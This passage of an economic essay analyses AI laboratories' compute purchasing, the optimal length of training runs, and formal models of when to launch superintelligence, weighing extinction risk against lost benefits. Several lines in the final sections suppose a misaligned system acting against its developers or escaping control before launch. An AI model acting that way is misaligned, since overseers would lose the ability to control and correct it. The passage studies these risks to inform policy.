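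Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. They are far easier to leave because they have 90-day exit clauses that take effect in early 2027. SpaceX can also use those clauses, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it most needs it.

Some suppliers also finance Anthropic. Google has offered up to $20 billion, and Amazon up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. Part of Google's funding depends on revenue targets, and Google may defer it if Anthropic misses them, so that money might not be available when demand is weak and Anthropic needs it.

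A company can reduce the cost of a surplus by renting it out. If it recovers half the cost, *o* in the worked example falls from $1 to 50 cents, the ratio rises to 80 percent and the recommended order rises from $133 billion to $207 billion. The rent it gets depends on why it has a surplus. If its customers have moved to a rival, the rival needs chips and will pay well for them. xAI, for instance, rented out Colossus while Anthropic was short of compute. If demand for AI has fallen everywhere, many companies will offer chips at once and few will want to rent them.

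The price of a chip's computing also falls as the chip ages. If new chips did 40 percent more work per dollar each year, the same amount of computing would cost about half as much after two years and less than a fifth as much after five. A laboratory with a long contract would still be paying the original price. Power contracts outlast the chips. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. A laboratory that signs one is betting that it will want electricity for several future generations of chips.

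Patel suggested that if models really are as good as human geniuses, a laboratory with too few customers could use its spare compute to have them do AI research. Amodei replied that the returns diminish. Raising research's share of a $100 billion budget from 50 to 70 percent gives it only 1.4 times as much compute, and he thinks the extra $20 billion would often earn more if the company spent it on serving customers or hiring engineers. Research may make a surplus valuable in the long run, but it does not bring in cash to pay this year's bills, so it reduces the cost of a surplus more than the risk of bankruptcy.

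The other way to limit the danger is to get customers to commit as well. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts with minimum payments they cannot cancel. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in future contracted revenue, which is small compared with its own commitments.

### The value of waiting

The order-quantity rule treats the order as a single choice that the company must make today. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck studied what changes when a firm can wait. Their central point is that an irreversible investment gives up the option to decide later with better information, and that this option has value. A positive expected profit is therefore not enough to justify investing now.

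Suppose a block of capacity costs a company $100 billion and will turn out to be worth either $180 billion or $60 billion, with equal probability. Ordering now gives an expected profit of $20 billion. If the company instead waits a year to learn the value and orders only if it is $180 billion, its expected profit is $40 billion, or about $36 billion when discounted at 10 percent. Waiting is worth about $16 billion more because it avoids the loss in the bad case.

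However, waiting also delays the company's capacity by a year. If that delay would cost more than $36 billion in the good case, because customers have gone elsewhere or prices have fallen, the company should order now.

The general version of the rule weighs the same two considerations. A firm should invest only when the project's value reaches *β* ÷ (*β* − 1) times its cost, where

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √[((*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½)² + 2*r*/*σ*²]

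Here *r* is the interest rate, *σ* is the yearly volatility of the project's value, and *δ* is the return that the firm gives up for each year it waits. With *r* and *δ* at 4 percent and *σ* at 20 percent, *β* is 2, so the project must be worth twice what it costs before the firm should invest. At a volatility of 60 percent, the threshold rises to 6.3 times the cost, but if *δ* also rises to 30 percent, the threshold falls to about 1.7. AI capacity combines high uncertainty with a high cost of delay, so the theory alone does not determine whether a laboratory should wait. That depends mainly on how much business it would lose by waiting a year.

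Long construction times weaken the case for waiting. If a laboratory postpones a 2026 order to learn more about demand in 2028, its chips will arrive in 2029, too late to meet that demand. Laboratories do better to keep some choices open after signing, by ordering in stages or paying for the right to cancel. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX work this way, as does a clause in its Microsoft contract that lets it cancel capacity Microsoft never delivers.

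### When new supply lowers its own price

*AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) adds another reason to hold back. It models power plants for data centres in Texas, not chips, but an investor in power plants faces a similar problem because building is slow and irreversible and demand is uncertain.

In the model, new data centres arrive at random, about 26 a year, and need 0.225 gigawatts each on average. Their sizes vary so widely that the typical one is much smaller, with a median of only about 0.03 gigawatts, while a few giant sites account for much of the growth. Power plants also come into service at random times, though the investor can raise the rate by spending more effort on construction. The electricity price *P* then adjusts until demand equals supply:

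*I* × *F*₁(*P*) + *X* × *F*₂(*P*) = *S*

*I* is what ordinary users would consume at a reference price of $30 per megawatt-hour, and *X* is what data centres would consume at that price. *F*₁ and *F*₂ scale each group's demand as the price changes, and *S* is supply. Data centres are less sensitive to price, so they gradually crowd out other users. With ordinary demand growing at 3 percent a year, data-centre demand growing by 6 gigawatts a year and no new plants, the price doubles to $60 within ten years.

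High prices should attract investment, but each new plant lowers the price that the investor's existing plants earn. Once that loss exceeds the revenue from another plant, the investor does best to stop building, even though demand is still growing. Cloud companies with large fleets of chips might have the same incentive. This incentive exists only if one investor owns enough of the market to move the price. If a rival is going to build anyway, the price will still fall, and an investor who holds back loses the revenue to that rival.

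### Buying before rivals do

Competition can make it worthwhile for a company to order more capacity than it expects to need. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established firm may build spare capacity to keep others out of its market. Potential entrants see that the firm could expand output and drive down prices, so they stay away.

Dixit pointed out in 1980 that the threat works only if the firm would carry it out once a rival had entered. Money already spent on capacity helps make the threat credible. If *w* is the cost of running a unit of capacity and *k* is the cost of building it, a firm with spare capacity can produce one more unit for *w*, while a firm without it pays *w* + *k*. The firm that built early therefore has a reason to produce more and charge less. In Dixit's version, it builds only capacity that it would use after a rival's entry, so none of it stands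 idle.

Contracts with minimum payments have much the same effect on a laboratory. It owes rent on its chips whether or not it uses them, so selling its services at low prices is better than leaving the chips idle. A rival considering entering the same market therefore has to expect a price war.

A company that orders early may also take supply that a rival would have used, since chip factories can make only so many chips a year, but this helps the company only if it survives long enough to use what it ordered. Amodei doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would be much more useful than $300 billion. Patel replied that it would be if a competitor were buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain but said that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

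### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI became the best-known aggressive buyer, and it argued for its approach in an April 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI gave its capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and planned to reach 30 by 2030. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have only 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that adding capacity rapidly and consistently had let it support wider adoption. OpenAI also described Anthropic as short of compute. Kim, too, thought Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand.

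The comparison for 2025 is plausible, even though it comes from a competitor. It puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.4 times Anthropic's, and Epoch AI's chip counts show the same ratio.

Anthropic looks less cautious when its orders are set against its revenue. At the end of 2025 OpenAI expected annualised revenue of more than $20 billion, while Anthropic had about $9 billion. For each dollar of revenue, then, Anthropic had more compute than OpenAI. Zinner reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was roughly double its revenue in the first six months of 2025. By the same months of 2026 the bill had fallen to 55 percent of revenue, because sales had grown much faster than the capacity Anthropic had committed to. (That implies about $9 billion of spending, less than the roughly $12 billion in Kahn's figures, so the two reports evidently count different costs.)

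Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. By Amodei's account, a laboratory profits when it has underestimated demand, so this cash flow means that Anthropic ordered too little capacity.

Anthropic then rushed to buy capacity. In April it promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts and arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027, according to InterCapital's summary. Only the SpaceX deal in May supplied much capacity immediately, and Anthropic may have paid extra for the speed. Amodei put the usual cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has about 0.3 gigawatts, and part of Colossus 2. Unless its share of Colossus 2 is large, the price per gigawatt was well above Amodei's range.

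It is harder to establish how far Anthropic had to ration its customers. Amodei says unexpected demand takes compute away from research. But by Kahn's figures, Anthropic still spent four times as much on compute for research as on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If customers ran into limits, it was partly because the company had decided to protect its research.

Forecasts from both companies, and OpenAI's forecast about its rival, soon went wrong:

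| Forecast | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026 | December 2025 | Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year |
| Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2027 (OpenAI's estimate) | April 2026 | By September its chip supplier Broadcom expected 5 gigawatts of demand from it in 2027 alone |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue would be about $62 billion in late 2026 | OpenAI's internal forecast for the fourth quarter | It was about $50 billion at the end of November |

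The Broadcom figure comes from 22V Research (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's deals total more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade, about the same as OpenAI's plan. OpenAI's head start did not prevent Anthropic from securing capacity. Pre-empting a rival is difficult when suppliers profit from keeping a second customer in business. Amazon, Google and SpaceX all had capacity to sell, and Amazon and Google also owned shares in Anthropic.

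In the most recent of these results, OpenAI's revenue had barely moved in two months and was about 20 percent below internal expectations, according to anonymous sources cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The sources blame the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. Earlier, in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by a comparatively weak 45 percent, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to how its models compared with OpenAI's. Neither Forlini's sources nor Mowshowitz blame a shortage of chips. A laboratory's demand can evidently rise or fall with a single release, and no forecast made two years ahead can anticipate that.

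Anthropic's revenue now appears to be higher than OpenAI's, but the two companies may count revenue differently. Batycka's *OpenAI’s Internal Memo Attacks Anthropic Over Revenue* reports that OpenAI accused Anthropic in an internal memo of inflating a $30 billion figure by roughly $8 billion through the way it records sales through Google and Amazon. If the memo is right and the same proportion held in the third quarter, Anthropic's $67 billion would fall to about $49 billion, roughly level with OpenAI.

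One weak quarter does not show that OpenAI ordered too much. Its long-term forecast is less extreme than its planned compute spending suggests. Stan reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) that OpenAI expected revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. That requires revenue to multiply by about 1.8 each year. In 2025 it multiplied by 3.5, from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). While OpenAI's planned compute spending to 2030 rose from $600 billion to $856 billion, its forecast cash burn fell slightly because partners were financing much of the construction. Part of the increase in planned spending may also come from a broader definition that includes infrastructure.

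OpenAI has about $130 billion in cash and expects to burn $45 billion this year. At that rate, its cash would last nearly three years. The first sign of financial strain is in its fundraising. Forlini reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion round even after lowering both the amount and the valuation.

Anthropic no longer looks like a cautious buyer. Its purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would not quite cover the $70.7 billion. Anthropic has ample cash for now. It had $131 billion on hand in October by Mowshowitz's count, and its stock-market listing in November raised another $81 billion, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). After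 that it depends on growth, and it says in its prospectus that it expects its growth rate to decline.

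## When to start a large training run

A laboratory that has secured its chips still has to choose when to start training. An earlier start leaves more time to train before the model is due, but a later one can use better chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) turns this trade-off into a formula for the longest run that makes economic sense.

### Deriving the limit

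Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget and must finish its model by date *T*. It spends the whole budget on chips on the start date *S*. Each dollar then buys *H*(*S*) units of computing per year, and this amount grows at a steady rate *g*:

*H*(*S*) = *H*₀ × e^(*gS*)

The run lasts *T* − *S* years, so each dollar yields

*F*(*S*) = (*T* − *S*) × *H*(*S*)

Waiting one more day makes every remaining day of the run slightly more productive, but there is one day fewer. The best start date is where the two effects cancel:

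d*F*/d*S* = *H*(*S*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1] = 0, so *T* − *S* = 1/*g*

The best length for a training run depends only on the rate of improvement, *g*, not on the deadline or the budget. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years, which makes *g* about 0.28 a year. If nothing else improved, the best run would last about three and a half years.

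A run of length *L* yields a fraction *gL* × e^(1 − *gL*) of the maximum, so a run half the best length still yields 82 percent, and one twice the best length yields 74 percent. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out very long runs than for choosing a start date.

The idea predates large AI models. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) made a half-joking case for "slacking" by asking how to finish a calculation of fixed size soonest. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it is best to wait until the calculation would take 18 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 26 months, which is again 1/*g*, and to start at once if it would already take less. A calculation that would take 41 months on today's machines finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year and then buys a new computer.

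### From fifteen months to nine

Training methods improve over time, and so do chips. A method that reaches the same result with half the computing has the same effect as doubling the computing power, so the two growth rates add. The best length for a training run, in months, is 12 ÷ ln(*G*), where *G* is the factor by which chips and methods together improve in a year.

| What improves while the laboratory waits | Estimates from | Combined growth per year | Best length of run |
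|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2022 | 1.3 times | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 2022 | 2.3 times | 14.6 months |
| Chips and methods | 2025 | 4 times | 8.6 months |
| Chips and budget | 2022 | 3.7 times | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | 2022 | 6.4 times | 6.5 months |

The limit on the length of a training run fell from about 15 months to about nine, almost entirely because of a new estimate of how fast methods improve. The 2022 estimate, 1.7 times a year, was based on computer-vision research that predated much of the work on language models. In July 2025 Epoch AI raised it to 3 times a year, while its estimate of how fast chips improve barely changed. The range for the new estimate is 2 to 6 times a year, so the limit could be from 6 to 14 months.

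The last two rows include budgets because a laboratory that waits may also have more money to spend. Epoch AI now gives this less weight, since a laboratory can buy chips as the money arrives and add them to a run already under way. But much of the computing then happens late in the run, when the methods chosen at the start are out of date. Epoch AI's calculation for this case, added to the original report in May 2026, gives 10.2 months at the 2022 rates. With the 2025 rates for chips and methods, and the computing power used for training growing 3.2-fold a year, the same equation gives about seven months.

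Even the 2025 estimate may understate the pace of progress in late 2026. Ajeya Cotra calculated that Anthropic's methods are improving two to three times as fast as before. If that speedup multiplied the threefold yearly gain in the same way, the limit would fall to between 3.3 and 4.8 months. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a September 2026 paper from the AI company Magic, reports matching a leading open-weight Chinese model with about one fiftieth of the computing, for around $500,000. This is a comparison with other companies' published models rather than a yearly rate, but it suggests how much a laboratory could lose by committing to an old recipe.

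Nobody can measure the rate of improvement precisely, partly because it depends on the size of the run. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a design that activates only part of a network at a time saves 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A laboratory that tests new methods only on small models could therefore underestimate what it would gain by waiting.

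### When runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI's central forecast is that developers will reach the limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. This assumes that runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year.

Most of that lengthening happened early. Epoch AI lists run lengths of 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020, 64 for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 95 for GPT-4 in 2023. After that, the largest runs on the list stayed close to three months: 100 days for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 90 for xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Some later runs were longer, including 180 days for Falcon-180B and 133 for LG's EXAONE 4.0, but each used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. If run lengths had resumed growing by a factor of 1.4 a year from Grok 3's 90 days, they would not reach 8.6 months until spring 2028.

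It matters if runs stop getting longer, because longer runs have increased training compute without requiring more chips or power. Epoch AI credits them with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020 but would have grown only 3.2-fold if every run had lasted equally long. Measured in logarithms, the contribution of longer runs is closer to a quarter. After three years at the slower rate, the largest run would be 33 times its present size, compared with 111 times at the faster rate.

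Developers can make up the difference by using more chips at once. Grok 3 trained for five fewer days than GPT-4 but used about 17 times as much compute, which amounts to more than fourfold growth a year. Google also spread the training run for Gemini 2.5 Pro over several clusters, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year, so the largest run can grow faster than that only while it takes a rising share of the world's supply.

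### Chips that outlast the run

The formula assumes that a laboratory buys chips for one run and discards them afterwards, but a frontier laboratory keeps using them for other work. Unless a delivery is due, a laboratory that already has its chips gains only better methods by waiting. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the best run lasts 10.9 months. This seems to favour longer runs, but a laboratory with a large fleet could instead use more chips for less time. For example, it could put 100,000 chips on a run for nine months, or use them for experiments for six months and then put 300,000 chips on the run for three. Both plans use the same amount of computing on the run and finish on the same day, but the second starts with methods that are 1.7 times as efficient.

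On this reasoning, a laboratory should make its training runs as short as it can by using as many chips as possible at once. Sevilla and colleagues similarly argue that developers who rent chips have an incentive to wait until close to the deadline and then rent a great many. In practice, nobody can rent a million chips for a week, and adding chips to a run eventually stops speeding it up. Long runs make most sense for a developer that cannot get more chips or cannot make them work together.

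Chips improve in jumps every year or two. If chips twice as good will arrive in *w* months, waiting for them provides more total compute by the deadline only when the deadline is more than 2*w* months away. A laboratory whose model is due in three months should wait only if the new chips will arrive within six weeks.

Past training runs mostly stayed within the limit, but their developers do not seem to have followed the reasoning behind it. In 2023 students mentored by Epoch AI researchers compared the model with 95 earlier runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit at the time, 5.4 months. The average run used chips that were two and a half years old and cost about twice as much per unit of computing as the best available. The trade-off predicts that runs on better chips would be shorter, but they were not consistently so. The largest runs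 showed the same pattern. The students were more than 95 percent confident that developers had not chosen run lengths in the way the model describes. Their sample includes many academic projects and ends before the largest clusters were built, so it is weaker evidence about a company that spends billions of dollars on chips.

### Upgrading a model in mid-run

Developers regularly save partly trained models, so they can in principle move a model to new chips or change the training method partway through. If switching had no drawbacks, there would be little reason to delay a start. But a model designed for old chips may use new ones poorly, because the new chips differ in memory and in the number formats they handle fastest. Some improvements also change the structure of the network itself, and the old model may be no use as a starting point.

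OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, for 296 days and changed its design and settings throughout. It then trained a new system from scratch with the final design. The new system beat the original in 98 percent of games after only 20 percent as much training. OpenAI could not have started with the final design, because it discovered much of it during the first run, but the result suggests that upgrading a model during training can take more training and produce a much weaker model than starting from scratch.

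Reinforcement learning also weakens the case for waiting, because it begins after pretraining. A laboratory can start pretraining now and use whatever reinforcement-learning methods exist several months later. It can also release several models built on the same pretrained one. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 was not. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's loss record that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training.

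During those years, a laboratory would have gained little by postponing pretraining until methods improved. That seems to have changed in early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. If better methods were the cause, a laboratory that began a nine-month run in autumn 2025 would have been committed to older methods when much better ones appeared. Assuming a smooth growth rate hides this risk, which is one reason Sevilla and colleagues think uncertainty favours shorter runs than their formula gives.

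### The value of being first

Laboratories rarely face a fixed deadline. They can release a model a month later if another month of training seems worthwhile, but they lose customers and attention by waiting. Sevilla and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't require a real deadline, because the most compute-intensive new model in any quarter will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length.

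The answer is the same without a deadline if a laboratory wants its model to be as far ahead of its rivals as possible at release. After *L* months of training, another month increases the model's training compute by a fraction 1/*L*. If training compute grows 4.8-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows about 14-fold a year, or at a continuous rate of 22 percent a month. After about four and a half months, another month of training adds less than that, so a longer run reduces the model's lead at release.

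This is the last row of the earlier table with newer rates, and it is a much tighter limit than nine months. It still leaves out the extra money a company can earn by releasing first. A lead can be brief. In Epoch AI's data on the highest capability scores, nine models set a new record between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, about one every six weeks. OpenAI often beat its own previous best, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record for only 23 days before GPT-5.2 Pro took it.

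The pace of releases is also the best public clue to how laboratories trained in 2026, since they seldom disclose how long their runs last. OpenAI set records in December 2025, February 2026 and March 2026. It cannot have started a new three-month run after each release, so it must have overlapped its runs or built several releases on one pretrained model. Neither practice requires nine-month runs, and the last well-documented frontier runs took about three months. If the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run still gets about two thirds of the maximum compute per dollar, a modest loss in exchange for having a model ready when customers want it.

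*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January for safety reasons, rather than to get better chips or methods. The delay would still give Anthropic six weeks to improve its methods. If its methods improve threefold a year, that would shorten a three-month run by about a week and a half. If they improve two to three times as fast as that, the run would be roughly three to four weeks shorter, and the model would be only two or three weeks late.

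## What waiting costs and what it buys

Anthropic's six-week delay was meant to improve safety. A laboratory that waits for better chips can compare two amounts of computing, but one that waits for safety has to weigh a lower risk of catastrophe against the lives saved, economic growth and protection from other dangers that acting sooner might have brought. Much of the disagreement about the pace of AI comes from how people measure these risks and benefits.

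### When another month is worth it

Damon Binder gives the simplest version of the trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). People can launch a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, whenever they choose. With probability *r* the system is misaligned and humanity goes extinct. Otherwise humanity is safe for good. Until the launch, something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, could end humanity first, at a rate *δ*. If *S*(*t*) is the chance of surviving until date *t*, the chance of a good outcome from launching then is

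*W*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) × [1 − *r*(*t*)]

Waiting lowers *S* but also lowers *r* as safety work advances. Differentiating *W* shows that waiting helps as long as

−d*r*/d*t* > *δ* × (1 − *r*)

The left side is how fast the launch risk is falling, and the right side is the rate at which humanity loses futures that a launch would have saved.

Binder cares only about reaching the good outcome, so the model puts no price on getting its benefits late. To add one, let *b* be the benefits lost in a month, as a fraction of the value of a successful launch. People should then wait while

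fall in launch risk over the next month > *δ* × (1 − *r*) + *b*

Suppose a launch today carries a 10 percent risk, safety work removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each month, the background danger is 0.05 percent a month, and the benefits lost by waiting, *b*, are 0.1 percent a month. Waiting another month lowers the launch risk by 0.2 percentage points and loses 0.045 + 0.1 = 0.145 points, so it is worthwhile. It remains so until the launch risk falls to 7.3 percent, after about 15 and a half months. If waiting lost no benefits, the best wait would be nearly six years. If *b* were still 0.1 percent but safety work removed only 1 percent of the remaining risk each month, it would be best to launch at once.

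When launch risk falls at a steady proportional rate *λ*, Binder's original condition gives a cut-off of *r* = *δ* ÷ (*δ* + *λ*). With a background danger *δ* of 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falling by 10 percent a year, the cut-off is about 1 percent. A government that fears for its own survival might put *δ* nearer 1 percent, and would then launch at a risk of about 9 percent. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 5 percent could therefore make the world less safe, because that government would then launch when humanity would do better to keep waiting.

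### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger that delay affects differently. State risk grows with the time spent at a capability level, because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions and people have repeated chances to misuse it. Step risk comes with each advance, because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model. Step risk depends on how far the frontier advances, not on how long the advance takes.

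A hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time:

total hazard = (state hazard per month × months) + step hazard

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

Suppose an advance takes 12 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a one-time step hazard of 0.30. The total hazard is 0.42, which means a 34 percent chance of catastrophe. If developers take 24 months over the same advance and learn nothing in the extra time, the state hazard doubles from 0.12 to 0.24 and the step hazard stays the same. The total rises to 0.54, and the chance of catastrophe to 42 percent.

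Learning can reverse this result. If safety research during the longer period halves both hazards, the total hazard falls to 0.27 and the chance of catastrophe to 24 percent. The slower schedule is safer only if learning reduces the hazards by more than 22 percent on average. In Gan's model, what researchers learn in one month also protects every later AI model, so early learning can offset a good deal of extra exposure. A complete pause stops step risk while it lasts, but the AI models already in use remain dangerous.

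### Lives lost and the danger of standing still

The most direct harm from delay is the deaths that advanced AI might have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that 170,000 people die each day worldwide, and expects superintelligence to be able to cure disease and reverse ageing. If Anthropic's six-week delay postponed these advances by six weeks, about 7 million more people would die, or 0.09 percent of those alive. By that count, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by at least about a tenth of a percentage point.

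Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if ageing stopped. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* is below 97 percent. The limit is this high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

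Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speed can be safer even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. In their basic model all risk is state risk, and it depends on the level of technology, *A*:

total hazard = ∫ [hazard at *A* ÷ speed of progress at *A*] d*A*

Advancing technology twice as fast halves the time spent at each dangerous level. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster cannot make survival less likely. If it does fall, going faster brings safety sooner. Stopping at any level where the hazard is above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its state in 1924. Life might be less dangerous for a while, but people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs again.

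Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more income for safety. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls, as pollution often does when a country develops. In the 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

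The gain in their worked example is small, however. Humanity starts with a 65 percent chance of long-term survival and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If getting AI a decade sooner added a one-off extinction risk of more than 1.1 percent, it would lower the chance of survival overall.

Step risk also weakens the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard grows with the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. At *ζ* = 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because people run the same dangerous experiments on a different schedule. Above 1, experiments are more dangerous when they happen together, so going faster adds risk unless safety policy responds strongly enough. One precaution can sometimes cover many experiments, as wastewater monitoring does by giving early warning of any pandemic.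 But a permanent halt avoids step risk altogether.

The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. A laboratory that moves compute into capability research resembles that case more than a general speed-up, because it advances AI without necessarily improving the means of controlling it.

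### How much risk growth can justify

Delay also costs income. If AI raised economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave income about 8 percent lower in every later year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk such growth would justify.

His answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for very fast growth. This is roughly the risk that builds up over 40 years at 1 percent a year, the rate in an example described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Economists measure the curvature of utility with a number that equals 1 in the logarithmic case. At 2 or 3, the risk worth accepting falls to 2 percent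 or less. Above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people become, so more income can never make up for a large risk of death. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same divide, and the planner in its model tolerates very little risk when the curvature is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

The case for speed is much stronger if AI will cure diseases than if it will only make people richer. Jones finds that if AI halved death rates as well as raising incomes, people with a curvature of 3 should accept a risk of about 25 percent. For someone thinking only of their own survival, dying because of AI is no worse than dying of cancer, so only the total risk of death matters.

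Societies can also reduce the risk by spending money instead of waiting. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's per capita income. If the risk falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

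### Pausing late

Once Bostrom allows launch risk to fall with time, the 97 percent figure no longer decides the matter. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. The number of life-years people can expect is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *λ*)

This is nearly Binder's cut-off, with individual deaths in place of human extinction. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent and *m*₁ at 0.07 percent. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year (*λ* = 0.105), the cut-off is 19 percent. The best wait is then eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. If it starts at 5 percent, launching at once is best.

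Bostrom's multiphase model also accounts for the possibility that safety work may go faster at some times than at others. Before a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. Bostrom assumes that risk then falls at 70 percent a year for the first three to four months, 25 percent a year for the next year and 5 percent a year for five years after that. At these rates, risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months, and by less than a quarter of what is left over the following five years.

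A pause is therefore worth most just after the system becomes available. One scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts that date five years away, with risk falling by 5 percent a year until then. The best pause before launch is about nine months if the risk today is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. But if the decision-maker can also speed up development, it is best in both cases to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years, so the launch comes 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have become available. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent.

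The late pause also depends on being able to hold a very capable system safely while researchers study it. Bostrom's main scenarios include no added danger during this period. If the system could escape control before launch, or if slightly weaker systems were already helping people make weapons, the pause would carry a high state risk. When Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause, the wait shrinks from nine months to less than four.

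Bostrom also considers safety tests, which replace a fixed launch date with a rule for responding to evidence. The tests don't help if decision-makers would launch after a failure anyway. A system with a launch risk of *r* fails each test with probability *r*, so the tests can identify a very risky system but rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to three and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk.

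Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong in practice. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move the work to less careful developers, or leave an overhang that makes later progress more explosive. A temporary pause could also become permanent if each new set of decision-makers found its own reason to wait a little longer.

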